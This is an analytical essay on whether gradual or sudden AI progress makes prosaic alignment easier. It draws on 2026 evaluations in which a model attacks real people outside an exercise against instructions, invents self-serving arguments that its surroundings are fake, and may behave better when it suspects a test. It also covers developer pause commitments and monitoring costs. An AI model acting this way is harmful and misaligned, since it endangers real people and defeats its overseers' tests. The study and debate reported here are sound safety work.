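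To find out why the model attempted the attack, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in a simulation and added progressively more information indicating that the target was a real person outside the exercise. With sixteen such additions, Mythos 5 still went ahead in every run. When the researchers also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it went ahead in 3 of 25 runs. Yet if they stopped and asked it, the model usually said that the attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. Its training may therefore have carried over much better to direct questions than to decisions in the middle of a long task.

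The model's excuses were often bad. Järviniemi and colleagues identified fifteen kinds of invalid argument that models gave when asked whether the target was real. Mythos 5 used such arguments more than any other model they compared, including weaker models from Anthropic, so a lack of ability can't explain them. In about an eighth of its answers, it treated the 2026 date as a sign that its surroundings were fake, although Anthropic had released it in June 2026. Every invalid argument the researchers saw favoured the conclusion that would let the model continue. They suspect that training had rewarded models for reaching convenient conclusions when this helped them finish a task, but they didn't have enough information about the training to confirm it. Pachocki has a very similar fear about training on hard objectives, and he probably had Anthropic's incidents in mind when he described it.

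The researchers then tested eight models in 100 varied simulated scenarios. They measured how often each model tried to attack someone outside the exercise. When a model did not try, they looked in its reasoning for why it had stopped.

| Model | Attempted an attack | Main reason given for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of bounds or harmful |
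| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Anthropic's newer models did far better than Mythos 5, which could mean the company had corrected the fault. But the newer models were also much more likely to suspect an alignment test. Mythos 5 mentioned this possibility in only 2% of runs, and even when asked afterwards what the exercise was for, it named alignment as part of the purpose only 45% of the time. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment.

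Suppose Opus 5 were as badly disposed as Mythos 5 and would attack in 60% of the situations it took to be real. By the formula for recognised tests, it would have to recognise more than 98% of the tests, and attack in none of them, to bring the observed rate down to 1%. Test awareness alone seems unlikely to account for that, which suggests that at least some of the improvement was real. But a model can recognise a test without writing that down, so nobody can rule out test awareness as the full explanation.

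Anthropic has some independent evidence that its models really improved. Its assessment of the earlier incidents found that biased reasoning generally declined from one production model to the next on a held-out test, and that more alignment training reduced it further. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether better training or awareness of being tested explains why the newer models behaved better.

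The size of the improvement also depends on the test. When Anthropic recreated its Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30%. That is a real improvement, but much less reassuring than a fall from 60% to 1%. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 acted harmfully only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so the 30% figure might exaggerate what they would do in reality. The opposite error is also possible, because a model that suspects its alignment is being tested may look safer than it is.

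The result for GPT-6 Astra is especially hard to interpret. It attempted attacks more than four times as often as GPT-5.6 Sol, which Pachocki considers significantly less well aligned. But in 89% of runs it stated in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated, so it might have been more careful in a real exercise. It was still acting against its instructions, and being right about the simulation this time does little to excuse that if models are sometimes wrong. OpenAI found signs that its models thought they were in a simulation in 0.76% of its real internal traffic. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence of a fault even when the model says that nothing is real.

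Anthropic admits that its checks before release gave no warning of misalignment this severe. They had never included a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs that it was real with signs that it was simulated. Anthropic has since added one, but thinks other gaps are likely to remain.

A model may also pass a test because it lacks the skill to carry out the behavior being tested for. GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored 0%, but Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be wrong, while GPT-5.5 mostly reasoned that it would not work. The researchers could see this difference only because both models' reasoning was still readable. Among OpenAI's models, the rate rose with capability, from 0% for GPT-5.5 to 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% for GPT-6 Astra. Järviniemi and colleagues think that practical obstacles might partly explain this, because they stop weaker models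 more often. If so, steady growth in skill could expose a fault that had been there all along.

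## Competition, time and willingness to slow down

Good training methods and reliable tests help only if a developer has time to use them and is willing to act on the results. If a new model fails a safety test and its developer needs six months to find out why, the developer can take that time and stay ahead when its nearest rival is a year behind, but must give up either its lead or the investigation when the rival is only two weeks behind. AI capability could improve at the same pace in both cases.

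### Lead time and the number of rivals

How long a leading developer can pause without losing its lead depends on how quickly its rivals catch up. A developer that is 10 points ahead on some capability scale has six months if its rivals gain 20 points a year, but only three if they gain 40. The lead at the frontier now seems very small, at least among released models. About a week after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI had roughly matched its record score.

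Gradual progress tends to keep leads short because competitors have time to copy or rediscover each small improvement, whereas a company that made a sudden breakthrough might be alone at the frontier for a while. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* concedes that this kind of takeoff probably involves more developers and a wider spread of powerful models. It argues that reaching AGI early would limit this problem, since the frontier companies at the time of writing were few, Western and mostly willing to talk about risk.

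A pause by all developers is harder to arrange when there are more of them. If each has an independent 80% chance of joining, the chance that all join is 64% with two developers and 33% with five. The true chances could be higher, because some developers would join only once the others had. Having more developers also makes it more likely that one will make a fatal mistake. If each has an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one of five does so is about 23%.

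A jump could therefore have the advantage of letting a developer with a large lead stop without being overtaken. But the developer would still have to choose to stop, and it would be studying a system much stronger than any it had practised on.

### What safety costs

Developers will probably adopt a safety measure that requires them to give up nothing, whatever their rivals do. Most measures require giving up some money, speed or usefulness, and researchers often call this loss the alignment tax.

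OpenAI estimates that its expanded monitoring adds about 20% to the computation needed to run the monitored models, according to *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (Liu, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. If a company's computing power grows fourfold a year, a 20% increase in all its computing needs would set it back about seven weeks. A company can easily accept that delay if it leads by several months, but may feel that it can't if it leads by only a week.

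Limiting what a model can do may cost a company more, because customers notice. An Anthropic spokesman said in November that the company had limited some AI-research skills when it trained Fable 5.2, such as writing the low-level code that makes AI chips run efficiently. Pearl (2026) reports in *One AI Company’s ‘Overcaution’ Seems to Be Many Users’ ‘Sabotage’* that one user was so annoyed by Claude's behaviour on machine-learning research that he wrote a tool to send the work to rival models. Anthropic denies deliberately making Claude's answers about AI research worse when people use it. Either way, if customers can switch this easily, a company that limits its models loses business without doing much to slow the research it was worried about.

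### Small failures as warnings

Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, argued in 2022 that takeoff speed affects what safety researchers should work on. In a fast takeoff, the danger never looks much more obvious than it did in 2022, so the people already worried about it will have to do most of the alignment research. In a slow takeoff, much of the problem shows up early in weaker systems that companies want to sell. Many more researchers then work on it for ordinary commercial reasons, and the people who worried first should look for problems the industry is likely to miss. Choosing a research project therefore depends partly on predicting which dangers will be obvious, to whom, and when.

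The summer of 2026 looked much more like Shlegeris's slow takeoff. In August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it was slowing down. It cited its agents' intrusion at Hugging Face and early evidence that its coming model, Astra, might reach the highest level of hacking ability in its safety framework. Liu reports that OpenAI had stopped reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks. Some of that work had since resumed, but OpenAI was still holding back its largest planned run and using smaller runs to study how the models behaved.

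A survivable failure had prompted a leading company to stop part of its most valuable work, as believers in gradual progress would hope. The pause was also costly for a company under commercial pressure. Liu cites reports that investors were disappointed with OpenAI's second-quarter revenue of $6.7 billion, compared with more than $11.5 billion at Anthropic. However, two weeks is a short time, and Altman said that OpenAI still expected to release new models soon. Outsiders also have trouble telling whether a company paused for safety or because a training run was going badly, as some commenters on the announcement pointed out.

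Small failures can change minds outside the companies too. The philosopher Seth Lazar, a prominent sceptic in earlier debates, wrote that repeated evidence since GPT-4 had shown that people like Cotra were right about the risk of losing control of AI and people like him were wrong. *An Alien Mind Jakub Pachocki Warns Us* quotes him and another observer, who had taken comfort in the idea that models might be aligned by default because training selects a good character. After the Hugging Face intrusion, that observer no longer found the idea plausible.

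### Getting used to risk

Gradual progress also gives people many chances to get used to danger. A company would probably refuse to release a model that added twelve percentage points to the risk of catastrophe, but it might well release twelve models in a row that each added one point, since each would look much like the last.

Gradual progress can make it unclear when a company is supposed to act. Anthropic (2026) described this problem in February, after two and a half years of tying its safeguards to set levels of capability. It had expected other companies and governments to be persuaded to act when a model reached one of these levels. But while models clearly came close to some levels, nobody could say for certain whether they had passed them. Anthropic's models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can't easily argue that the risk is low, but passing those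 tests doesn't show that the risk is high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time the trial ended.

Anthropic says it added the safeguards in such cases as a precaution, but its uncertainty gave it a weak case for asking anyone else to act. A sudden jump past the threshold would have been more dangerous, but also much harder to dispute.

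Comparison with rivals can have a similar effect. Under its current policy, Anthropic may justify going ahead partly on the ground that its models add little to the risk other developers already impose. To limit abuse of this argument, the policy requires Anthropic to admit when it thinks the total risk is high, and requires its board and an oversight trust to approve any decision that relies heavily on the comparison. But if every developer reasons this way, the total risk can keep rising even if each is right that it adds little.

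### The overhang argument

Some people think developing AI sooner is safer than waiting. They worry about overhang, which is computing power (or another resource) that developers could use to build stronger AI but have not yet used. Suppose the largest possible training run grows fourfold a year as factories make more chips. If governments ban large runs for two years while factories keep making chips, the first run after the ban could use sixteen times as much computing power as the last one before it. Without the ban, developers would have built at least one model in between and learned from it.

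Sam Altman used a version of this argument in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, writing that many people at OpenAI thought the safest combination was "short timelines and slow takeoff speeds". In the outside reconstruction of OpenAI's strategy, which its two authors don't fully accept, time during takeoff is also worth more than time before it, because researchers can then experiment on powerful systems and governments can respond to real events. One commenter guessed that a pause gains about six months at the current level of AI and loses about three at a higher level. At that rate, pausing is a mistake if a month during takeoff is worth more than two months beforehand, and another commenter thought it was worth ten.

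One weak point in the argument for speed is that developers can make AI arrive sooner but may have little control over how fast takeoff is, which could depend mainly on the technology. A commenter illustrated this with invented odds. If takeoff will be fast whatever companies do and alignment is very hard, hurrying cuts humanity's chance of survival from 1% to 0%. If overhang matters a great deal and alignment is only tricky, hurrying might raise the chance from 5% to 50%. The case for speed therefore depends on already being fairly optimistic that developers can influence takeoff speed and that alignment is not too hard.

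For a pause to end in a sudden jump, somebody would also have to use the spare computing power all at once. Governments that could enforce a ban could presumably also make companies scale up in stages when it ended. Companies would probably order fewer chips if they couldn't use them for large training runs. A pause could also cover chip production, which depends on a fragile supply chain that a few countries could interrupt.

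MacAskill holds a milder version. In 2025 he was nearly undecided between faster and slower development, but leaned slightly towards faster. If AI starts improving itself while computing power is still scarce, he expects the acceleration to take longer and society to notice the danger earlier. He even thinks it would have been good if researchers had reached human-level software efficiency at the 1956 Dartmouth conference, where the field of AI began. Progress would then have depended on building computers, which is slower than improving software and easier to control.

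But MacAskill thinks the date of a rapid acceleration matters much less than how it happens and how people govern it. His best guess is that full automation of AI research would compress three to five years of progress into one year, which leaves some time to govern it. A critic replied that nobody is governing it. This reply is a strong objection to speeding up in the hope that governance appears in time, but it also supports MacAskill's view of what to work on.

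The implications of the overhang argument have also reversed since OpenAI adopted it. The argument was originally a reason to give up time before takeoff in order to gain time during takeoff. If METR is right that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in pace, mostly because of AI, takeoff may have begun, which would make the current months the most valuable ones under this argument. A short pause now would add little overhang, because at fourfold growth a year, the largest possible training run grows by about 5% in two weeks.

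### What developers promised in 2026

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, contained the best-known promise to stop. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic had committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced that commitment with nonbinding public goals and a separate list of recommendations for the whole industry.

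Anthropic's reason was competition. It argues that if one developer pauses and the others carry on, the least careful companies set the pace and the careful ones lose the ability to do useful safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral promises "if competitors are blazing ahead". This is a serious argument, but every other developer can use it too, and if they all accept it, nobody pauses. Anthropic said the situation it feared had not yet arisen.

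*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the change, points out that Anthropic had always reserved the right to drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. This weakens the charge that Anthropic broke a promise, but it also means the promise was less firm than many people had assumed.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, retains two conditional promises to delay. Both concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that can automate or dramatically accelerate AI research.

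| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close | To delay until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
| All competitors with such models can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained | To delay until its own protection is at least as good |
| The race is close and at least one competitor is careless | No commitment to delay, though it would "strongly consider" pausing |

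The last situation is probably the most dangerous, and gradual progress among several developers makes it more likely.

The acceleration counts as dramatic only if the pace of progress doubles, the automation of research plausibly accounts for much of the doubling, and progress seems likely to get faster still. If a normal year brought a ninefold gain from computing power and better algorithms together, a year at the doubled pace would bring an 81-fold gain. Cotra notes that Anthropic told prospective investors it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Crossing it would bring stricter security goals and, if Anthropic heavily redacted its risk report, an outside review, but it would not by itself stop any training.

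OpenAI's stated position is stronger in one way. Pachocki wrote in September that the company would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed", though he did not say what would count as needed or who would decide. He thinks no company can responsibly continue at full speed for much longer, and he wants mandatory safety standards enforced by auditors, governments or international bodies. But OpenAI was also using AI to go faster while it called for a slowdown. According to Constantin (2026), in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*, OpenAI reported on the same day as Pachocki's statement that its AI agents were doing 3.1 days of work for every day worked by a human.

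A few days later, Altman told staff that OpenAI might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals, according to Siddiqui's *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (2026). Agreement would be difficult. *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that when OpenAI slowed down in August, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg was arguing that the real danger was the concentration of AI in a few companies. Anyone who believes that has reason to distrust a pause arranged by the leading companies. Micah Carroll, who works at OpenAI on preparing for self-improving AI, welcomes voluntary slowdowns but doubts that every developer will slow down when necessary.

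On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories accuse Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI that the company itself says could escape human control, and of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges". The signatories include Soares of MIRI and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #86* that the statement gained more than 1,000 signatures within a week and that the share sale raised over $81 billion.

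"Quietly" is unfair, since Anthropic publicly explained the February change at length. In that explanation, it also answered the charge about pausing by arguing that pausing alone could make the world less safe. The signatories have a stronger case about the race itself. Anthropic has just sold $81 billion of shares, so it has many new owners who would lose money if it stopped, and the statement contains no proposal for terms on which Anthropic and its rivals could stop together.

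### When these conditions outweigh the curve

Developers' willingness to pause is the condition most likely to reverse a conclusion about prosaic alignment based only on the shape of the progress curve. Smooth growth helps because of what developers do between models. If they release the next model on schedule regardless of test results, smooth growth gives them little more than a detailed record of the approaching danger. Conversely, developers can slow a fast but smooth climb by pausing along the way. Pausing is less useful against a true jump, because nobody gets a warning beforehand and the first run of the new system may already be the critical attempt.

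The size of a developer's lead and the number of its rivals matter mostly because they determine whether it can pause without being overtaken. Five developers a week apart, all making gradual progress, could easily be in more danger than one careful developer a year ahead whose progress is somewhat uneven. An enforceable agreement to pause would largely remove that difference.

The burden of safety measures seems less likely to reverse the conclusion by itself, as long as it stays near the 20% OpenAI reports for monitoring. It would matter far more if developers could stay safe only by giving up automated AI research, which the leading ones regard as the key to staying ahead. Extra years before takeoff would help with work that doesn't need advanced models, such as writing laws and securing data centres, but they are a poor substitute for time spent studying systems that are nearly dangerous.

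## Why the two judgments go together and how they come apart

Researchers who expect a sudden jump in AI capability mostly expect alignment to be hard, while those who expect steady growth tend to be more hopeful. This could be because a jump makes alignment harder, or because something else causes both the jump and the difficulty. The distinction matters to anyone who hopes to make AI safer by smoothing its growth, since that would remove the difficulty caused by a jump but leave a common cause in place.

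A sudden jump in capabilities directly makes prosaic alignment harder because developers get less practice on weaker models and the gap between the new model and its overseers is wider. *takes on takeoff* adds that developers may be overconfident when the jump comes, because the methods that are about to fail will have worked on every earlier model.

The most discussed common cause of sudden progress and difficulty in alignment is a core of general intelligence. If one exists, finding it would probably cause a jump in capabilities, and a system that had it could act competently in situations very different from those in which its developers had checked its behaviour. The jump would then be a sign that alignment is difficult as well as a source of difficulty, so making progress more gradual would not remove the difficulty that comes from the core itself.

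The two judgments may be more closely linked in people's opinions than in fact. Kulveit points out in *Continuity Assumptions* that someone could consistently expect a smooth takeoff but a sudden gain in the generality of AI's reasoning. In practice, people who assume a jump in one variable tend to assume jumps in the others. They then picture two categories of AI, one too weak to kill anyone or to help with alignment, and one strong enough to do both. Kulveit suspects that intuitions about continuity come more from how people do mathematics than from observations about AI, and that few researchers change them much in response to evidence.

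### The exchange of 2022

A 2022 essay on AI governance treated the difficulty of alignment as independent of when takeoff happens and how fast, though a reader disputed this in the comments. The essay described three possibilities. If alignment happens by default, governments would mainly have to help people and AIs follow shared rules. If it needs prosaic methods that developers have to apply to each system, governments would have to make sure every early AGI went through the right procedures. If it needs proofs of safety that nobody yet knows how to produce, governments would have to prevent nearly all early attempts to build AGI.

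The commenter began by explaining that here, "correlated" can mean that learning about takeoff changes what a person should believe about alignment. Logic and physics presumably settle both how hard alignment is and how takeoff will go, so only one combination is really possible, but nobody knows which one.

The commenter gave several reasons to expect a link. Someone who expects human-level AI soon must expect fast progress, which suggests a fast takeoff. A fast takeoff makes alignment harder in practice because it leaves less time to solve it before somebody's unaligned AI becomes a threat.

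The commenter linked the two judgments mainly through the intrinsic difficulty of alignment. Pessimists like Yudkowsky doubt prosaic alignment largely because they expect AI to reach a core of general intelligence. They think that whatever kept the AI obedient will then suddenly fail, and that the AI may start deceiving people without an intermediate stage. People who expect more gradual growth have less reason to fear this. The commenter also noted that the abilities needed for alignment research might appear only after the jump, and that pessimists use human evolution to argue both that a jump will happen and that alignment is hard.

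The essay's author replied that the difficulty of alignment and the time available to solve it are separate questions, and that neither directly determines takeoff speed. The author gave two counterexamples to the idea that early AI means a fast takeoff. In one, progress stays fast until AI frees people from almost all work, then stops. After another long lull in AI research, somebody finds a new approach that can grow to superintelligence, either slowly or quickly. In the other, rising costs make progress very slow until AGI arrives and begins to improve itself, either almost instantly or very slowly.

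Both stories are plausible, and they weaken the link between the date of AGI and the speed of takeoff. But they don't affect the commenter's main reason, because neither bears on whether the cause of a jump also makes alignment hard.

The commenter accepted that the essay was about intrinsic difficulty, but still thought this difficulty was correlated with takeoff. They weren't sure how closely. They thought someone could expect a jump to a core of general intelligence and still trust prosaic alignment if AI could do enough useful alignment research before the jump, but pointed out that this was an extra assumption. The essay's author was not sure that prosaic alignment and a jump were compatible even under that assumption, and was more confident that slow-moving governance could help if the jump was far enough away.

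The exchange ended with the author conceding more than the commenter had asked for. If a jump would rule out prosaic alignment, then alignment difficulty and takeoff shape are not independent. The author had also agreed with the commenter about why Yudkowsky distrusts prosaic alignment, but called Yudkowsky's pessimism about governance mostly unrelated.

### An illustration with invented numbers

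A small calculation with invented numbers can separate the direct effect of a jump from the effect of a common cause. Suppose a core of general intelligence exists with probability 0.4. The probability of a jump is 0.8 if the core exists and 0.2 if it doesn't. The probability that prosaic alignment works is 0.2 if the core exists and 0.7 if it doesn't. Assume for now that the jump itself has no effect on whether alignment works.

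Before anyone knows whether there will be a jump, the chance that prosaic alignment works is 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.50. A jump with a core has probability 0.32 and a jump without one has probability 0.12, so about 73% of jumps involve a core. Learning that there is a jump should therefore lower confidence in prosaic alignment to 0.73 × 0.2 + 0.27 × 0.7, or about 0.34, even though the jump itself does no harm in this version. Learning that there is no jump should raise it to 0.63.

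Now add a direct effect by supposing that a jump also halves the chance of success.

| What people know | Common cause only | Common cause and direct effect |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| There is no jump | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| There is a jump | 0.34 | 0.17 |

Making progress smooth should raise confidence in prosaic alignment less than discovering that it is smooth. If governments forced developers to scale up in small steps, that would prevent any jump but wouldn't change whether a core exists. If smoothness and success are linked only by a common cause, the chance of success would stay at 0.50. If smoothness also has a direct effect on success, the chance would rise from 0.43 to 0.50. It would reach 0.63 only if people learned that progress was smooth without intervention, because only then would the smoothness be evidence against a core.

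Another variable can reverse the ranking. Suppose again that there is no halving, and that developers have an even chance of being able to see their models' faults, independently of everything else. With a core, prosaic alignment works with probability 0.35 if faults are visible and 0.05 if they are hidden. Without a core, the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.5.

| | Faults visible | Faults hidden |
|---|---|---|
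| No jump | 0.82 | 0.44 |
| Jump | 0.50 | 0.17 |

A jump with visible faults gives developers a better chance than smooth growth with hidden ones, provided the jump does no harm itself. If the jump also halved the chance of success, from 0.50 to 0.25, smooth growth with hidden faults would be better. The jump probably also affects how visible faults are, since tools for finding faults in one kind of model may not work on a very different one.

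### Why a slow takeoff might mean harder alignment

A slow takeoff could be a sign that alignment is hard, although people often take it to mean the opposite, as Larsen complains. Takeoff might be slow because research labour achieves little. For example, small experiments might be a poor guide to large models, and theory might not help much. Alignment researchers also depend on small experiments and theory, so their progress would be slow too. If research labour achieved a lot, AI capability would rise fast, but researchers might also solve alignment quickly.

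The direction of the correlation can matter a great deal. Suppose takeoff lasts either four years or one, and alignment takes either three years of work or six months, with even odds in each case. If the two are independent, there is a 25% chance that a short takeoff coincides with a hard problem and developers run out of time. That chance falls to zero if long takeoffs always go with hard problems, and rises to 50% if short takeoffs always do.

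The possibility of a core of general intelligence supports the opposite conclusion. If somebody could find such a core mostly from first principles, capability would rise quickly without any similar shortcut for alignment. The two arguments are compatible because the one about research labour links the difficulty of alignment to the speed of progress, when capability and alignment both depend on many small improvements, while the one about a core links it to the shape of progress. Someone who accepts both should find steady progress encouraging, but should take little comfort from slow progress except for the extra time it allows.

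### A jump from a new kind of AI

Byrnes has described in detail a cause that would both make AI progress jump and make alignment hard. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he predicts that large language models will never become superintelligent, and that somebody will eventually discover a different kind of algorithm that reaches superintelligence with far less effort. He cites the human brain as evidence that such an algorithm exists. He regards the cortex, the brain's outer layer, as more or less a single learning algorithm spread over about 100 million similar units. Its design has to fit into a fairly small genome, yet it was enough for people to develop farming, computers and rockets, and nobody knows how it works.

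Byrnes calls AI that uses the same tricks as the human brain "brain-like AGI". He expects it to go from seemingly irrelevant to superintelligent in at most about two years, with perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of research. By his account, in *AI 2027*, a scenario based on language models, AI does millions of person-years of research to cross the same gap. He guesses that one gaming graphics chip would be enough to train a brain-like AGI, so tens of thousands of groups could do it. He expects the change to be abrupt even if AI never improves itself. A developer with a secure lead could go slowly, but he thinks this would add months at best.

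He expects such a sharp change because of how the new AI would learn. Language models become capable quickly by imitating human text, but he thinks human knowledge then limits how far they can go. Brain-like AGI would have to build up its understanding from scratch, as AlphaZero did with board games. Most of the work would go into making it good enough for anyone to notice, and a system that could get that far by itself could probably keep improving.

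*Foom & Doom 2* (2025) argues that an AI that does not learn by imitation would also be much harder to align. Byrnes gives the made-up example of a language model attempting a difficult proof. Before training, its chance of writing a correct one is about 1 in 10^50. The chance rises to 0.1% after the model learns to predict human text, and to 30% after all its later training. On a logarithmic scale, imitation accounts for about 95% of that improvement. Imitation gives the model human habits as well as human skills. People who behave nicely are usually not waiting for an opportunity to betray someone, so a model that imitates them is probably not waiting for one either.

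A brain-like AGI would treat human behaviour only as information. If it saw a man queuing for ice cream, it would learn how to get ice cream but would not start wanting to fit in by queuing. Its desires would come from a reward function written in code, and nobody knows how to write one that makes an AI care about people for their own sake. Unless someone has a new idea, Byrnes expects such an AI to manipulate people as it would any other complicated object, and to act kind for as long as that was useful.

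In this account, the loss of imitation would cause both the jump in capabilities and the difficulty of alignment. But that loss could also be gradual. Byrnes warns that developers of language models are relying more on reinforcement learning, which selects for success by any means, and that this could erode the models' human-like niceness. Alignment would then become harder without a new kind of AI or a sudden jump in capabilities.

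Much of this depends on guesses about a technology that nobody has invented. Christiano's earlier arguments suggest that developers would use a new algorithm's advantages, such as speed and easy copying, to make up for its weaknesses before it reached human level. Byrnes answers that progress can be slow only if some bottleneck takes a long time to remove, and he can't think of one. Other critics expect a crude version of the algorithm to arrive first, probably in combination with language models. They think companies would run it on enormous clusters of chips and use it to automate much of AI research, more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming chip. This seems likely as long as the crude version is useful at all, because companies already have the chips and would have good reason to try it.

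Byrnes also predicted that language models would remain ordinary research aids, like programming software. That looks less plausible than it did in 2025, since AI agents have now outperformed human researchers on some well-defined alignment problems. If AI can do such research, it might also help find the algorithm he fears, though he says this would make little difference to what happened next.

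### What causes the jump

The effect of a jump on prosaic alignment depends partly on what caused it.

| Cause | What rises suddenly | Effect on current alignment methods |
|---|---|---|
| One narrow skill | Performance on a certain kind of task | They still apply, and the model's other weaknesses limit the damage |
| A larger training run | Many abilities, compared with the previous release | They still apply, but across a wider oversight gap |
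| Automated research | The pace of progress over time | They still apply, but developers have less time to use them |
| A new paradigm | Possibly everything, compared with all earlier trends | Many of them may have nothing left to work on |

Claude Mythos Preview's skill at exploiting software flaws was a narrow jump in capability. Its developer could respond with restrictions and repairs aimed at that one danger, without needing a new theory of alignment.

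A larger training run is harder to classify, because the same technique can produce a different kind of thinking at a larger scale. *takes on takeoff* distinguishes two possibilities. In the first, a model gains more of something it already had and passes a threshold, so its behaviour changes a great deal but its internal structure doesn't. Some alignment methods would fail, but researchers might find properties that stay the same across the threshold and build on them. In the second, a kind of thinking that had never worked in smaller models suddenly starts to work, and developers would be applying their usual methods to a model that is quite different inside. Many laboratories might discover such a change at about the same time, so it could be almost inevitable and still catch all of them unprepared.

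The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, expects automated research to cause the jump. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that AI will start improving itself within two to ten years, leading to a profound jump in capability. If automated researchers mostly refine language models, capability will jump relative to time, but perhaps not relative to research effort. Current methods would remain relevant, and the same AI labour could improve them. But automated researchers could also discover a new paradigm, and the two causes would then combine.

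Of these causes, only a new paradigm removes the methods themselves. Much of prosaic alignment consists of selecting good behaviour from what a model has learned from human text, asking it to follow written instructions, and reading its reasoning. All three might be impossible with an AI that learned without human text. Byrnes considers brain-like AGI a form of machine learning and compares it to DeepMind's game-playing program MuZero, so some prosaic work, such as research on how AIs exploit badly designed rewards, would still be useful even if research on chatbots' characters was not.

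However, a new paradigm doesn't have to cause a jump. Alexander argues in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) that new paradigms have tended to let existing trends continue after an older method stopped benefiting from more computing power. If language models stop improving, he expects a few months of confusion while companies try ideas they already have, then progress from the same level at about the same rate as before.

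Even if Alexander is right about capability, his argument is not reassuring about alignment. Capability could keep rising smoothly through the change while the methods that had kept earlier models safe stopped applying. Someone who judged safety from the capability trend would miss this. Even if a company's new models scored exactly as predicted on tests, the company would need to ask whether they still learned their values in the same way as earlier models.

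### Four combinations

The most familiar optimistic view is that AI progress will be gradual and alignment will be manageable. Shah holds a version of this view, and his reasons depend heavily on the direct effect.

The view that progress will be gradual but alignment will be hard gets less attention, although it is consistent. For example, the Redwood researcher's fear about models that pursue apparent success doesn't depend on a sudden jump. In *Continuity Assumptions*, Kulveit says that continuity does not solve alignment and may make some problems harder. He imagines a world in which each individual AI is almost perfectly aligned, but people still end up powerless and with no idea what is going on. Developers could succeed at prosaic alignment in the usual sense and still reach that outcome.

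Yudkowsky, Soares and Byrnes all expect AI to advance suddenly and alignment to be hard, but they disagree on some points. Yudkowsky has emphasized AI that improves itself, whereas Byrnes thinks the decisive step comes earlier, because an AI good enough at research to improve itself would already be good at everything else. Byrnes also considers alignment less intractable than Yudkowsky does, though still much harder than most researchers believe.

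Sudden change with manageable alignment is the least discussed combination. MacAskill and Pope come close to it, though neither is committed to a jump relative to research effort. MacAskill expects automated research to compress several years of progress into one, but in a comment on *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* he describes himself as more optimistic than many about AI takeover. Pope rejects the evolutionary argument for a sharp left turn, but still thinks AI research by AIs could make takeoff fast.

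The two "sudden" groups therefore expect the jump to have different causes. Those who expect existing methods to speed up can stay fairly optimistic about alignment, because the AI at the end may still resemble the AI at the beginning. Those who expect a core or a new paradigm have much less reason to expect that resemblance. People's views on what will cause the jump probably predict their views on alignment better than their views on takeoff speed do.

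### Smooth progress before a core

In the invented example, learning that there was no jump raised confidence in prosaic alignment from 0.50 to 0.63. In reality, people know only that no general jump has happened so far, which is what the core hypothesis predicts until somebody finds the core.

Suppose a quarter of the chance of a jump has already passed, whether or not a core exists. The probability of having seen no jump by now is then 0.80 with a core and 0.95 without one. The probability that a core exists falls only from 0.40 to 0.36, and confidence in prosaic alignment rises from 0.50 to 0.52. Most of the gain to 0.63 comes only after AI has passed through the levels of ability where a jump would be likely.

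Steady improvement in what AI can already do is even weaker evidence if the core consists of something else. In June 2026, Byrnes added an analogy to *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*, a 2023 essay whose title he had come to regret. Chess programs show no sign of levelling off, and each version of Stockfish, the leading program, easily beats the one before, but nobody expects Stockfish to take over the world. On a test of half chess puzzles and half sports trivia, it would get stuck at 50%, however strong its chess became. Byrnes thinks language models may likewise keep improving in many areas while still lacking whatever would let them transform the world.

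The analogy fits less well now that AI can do so many different things. Language models write software, prove theorems and do some alignment research, and each new area they master leaves fewer failures that a missing core could explain. But METR found in October that AI still could not by itself make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, so the missing abilities may matter a great deal.

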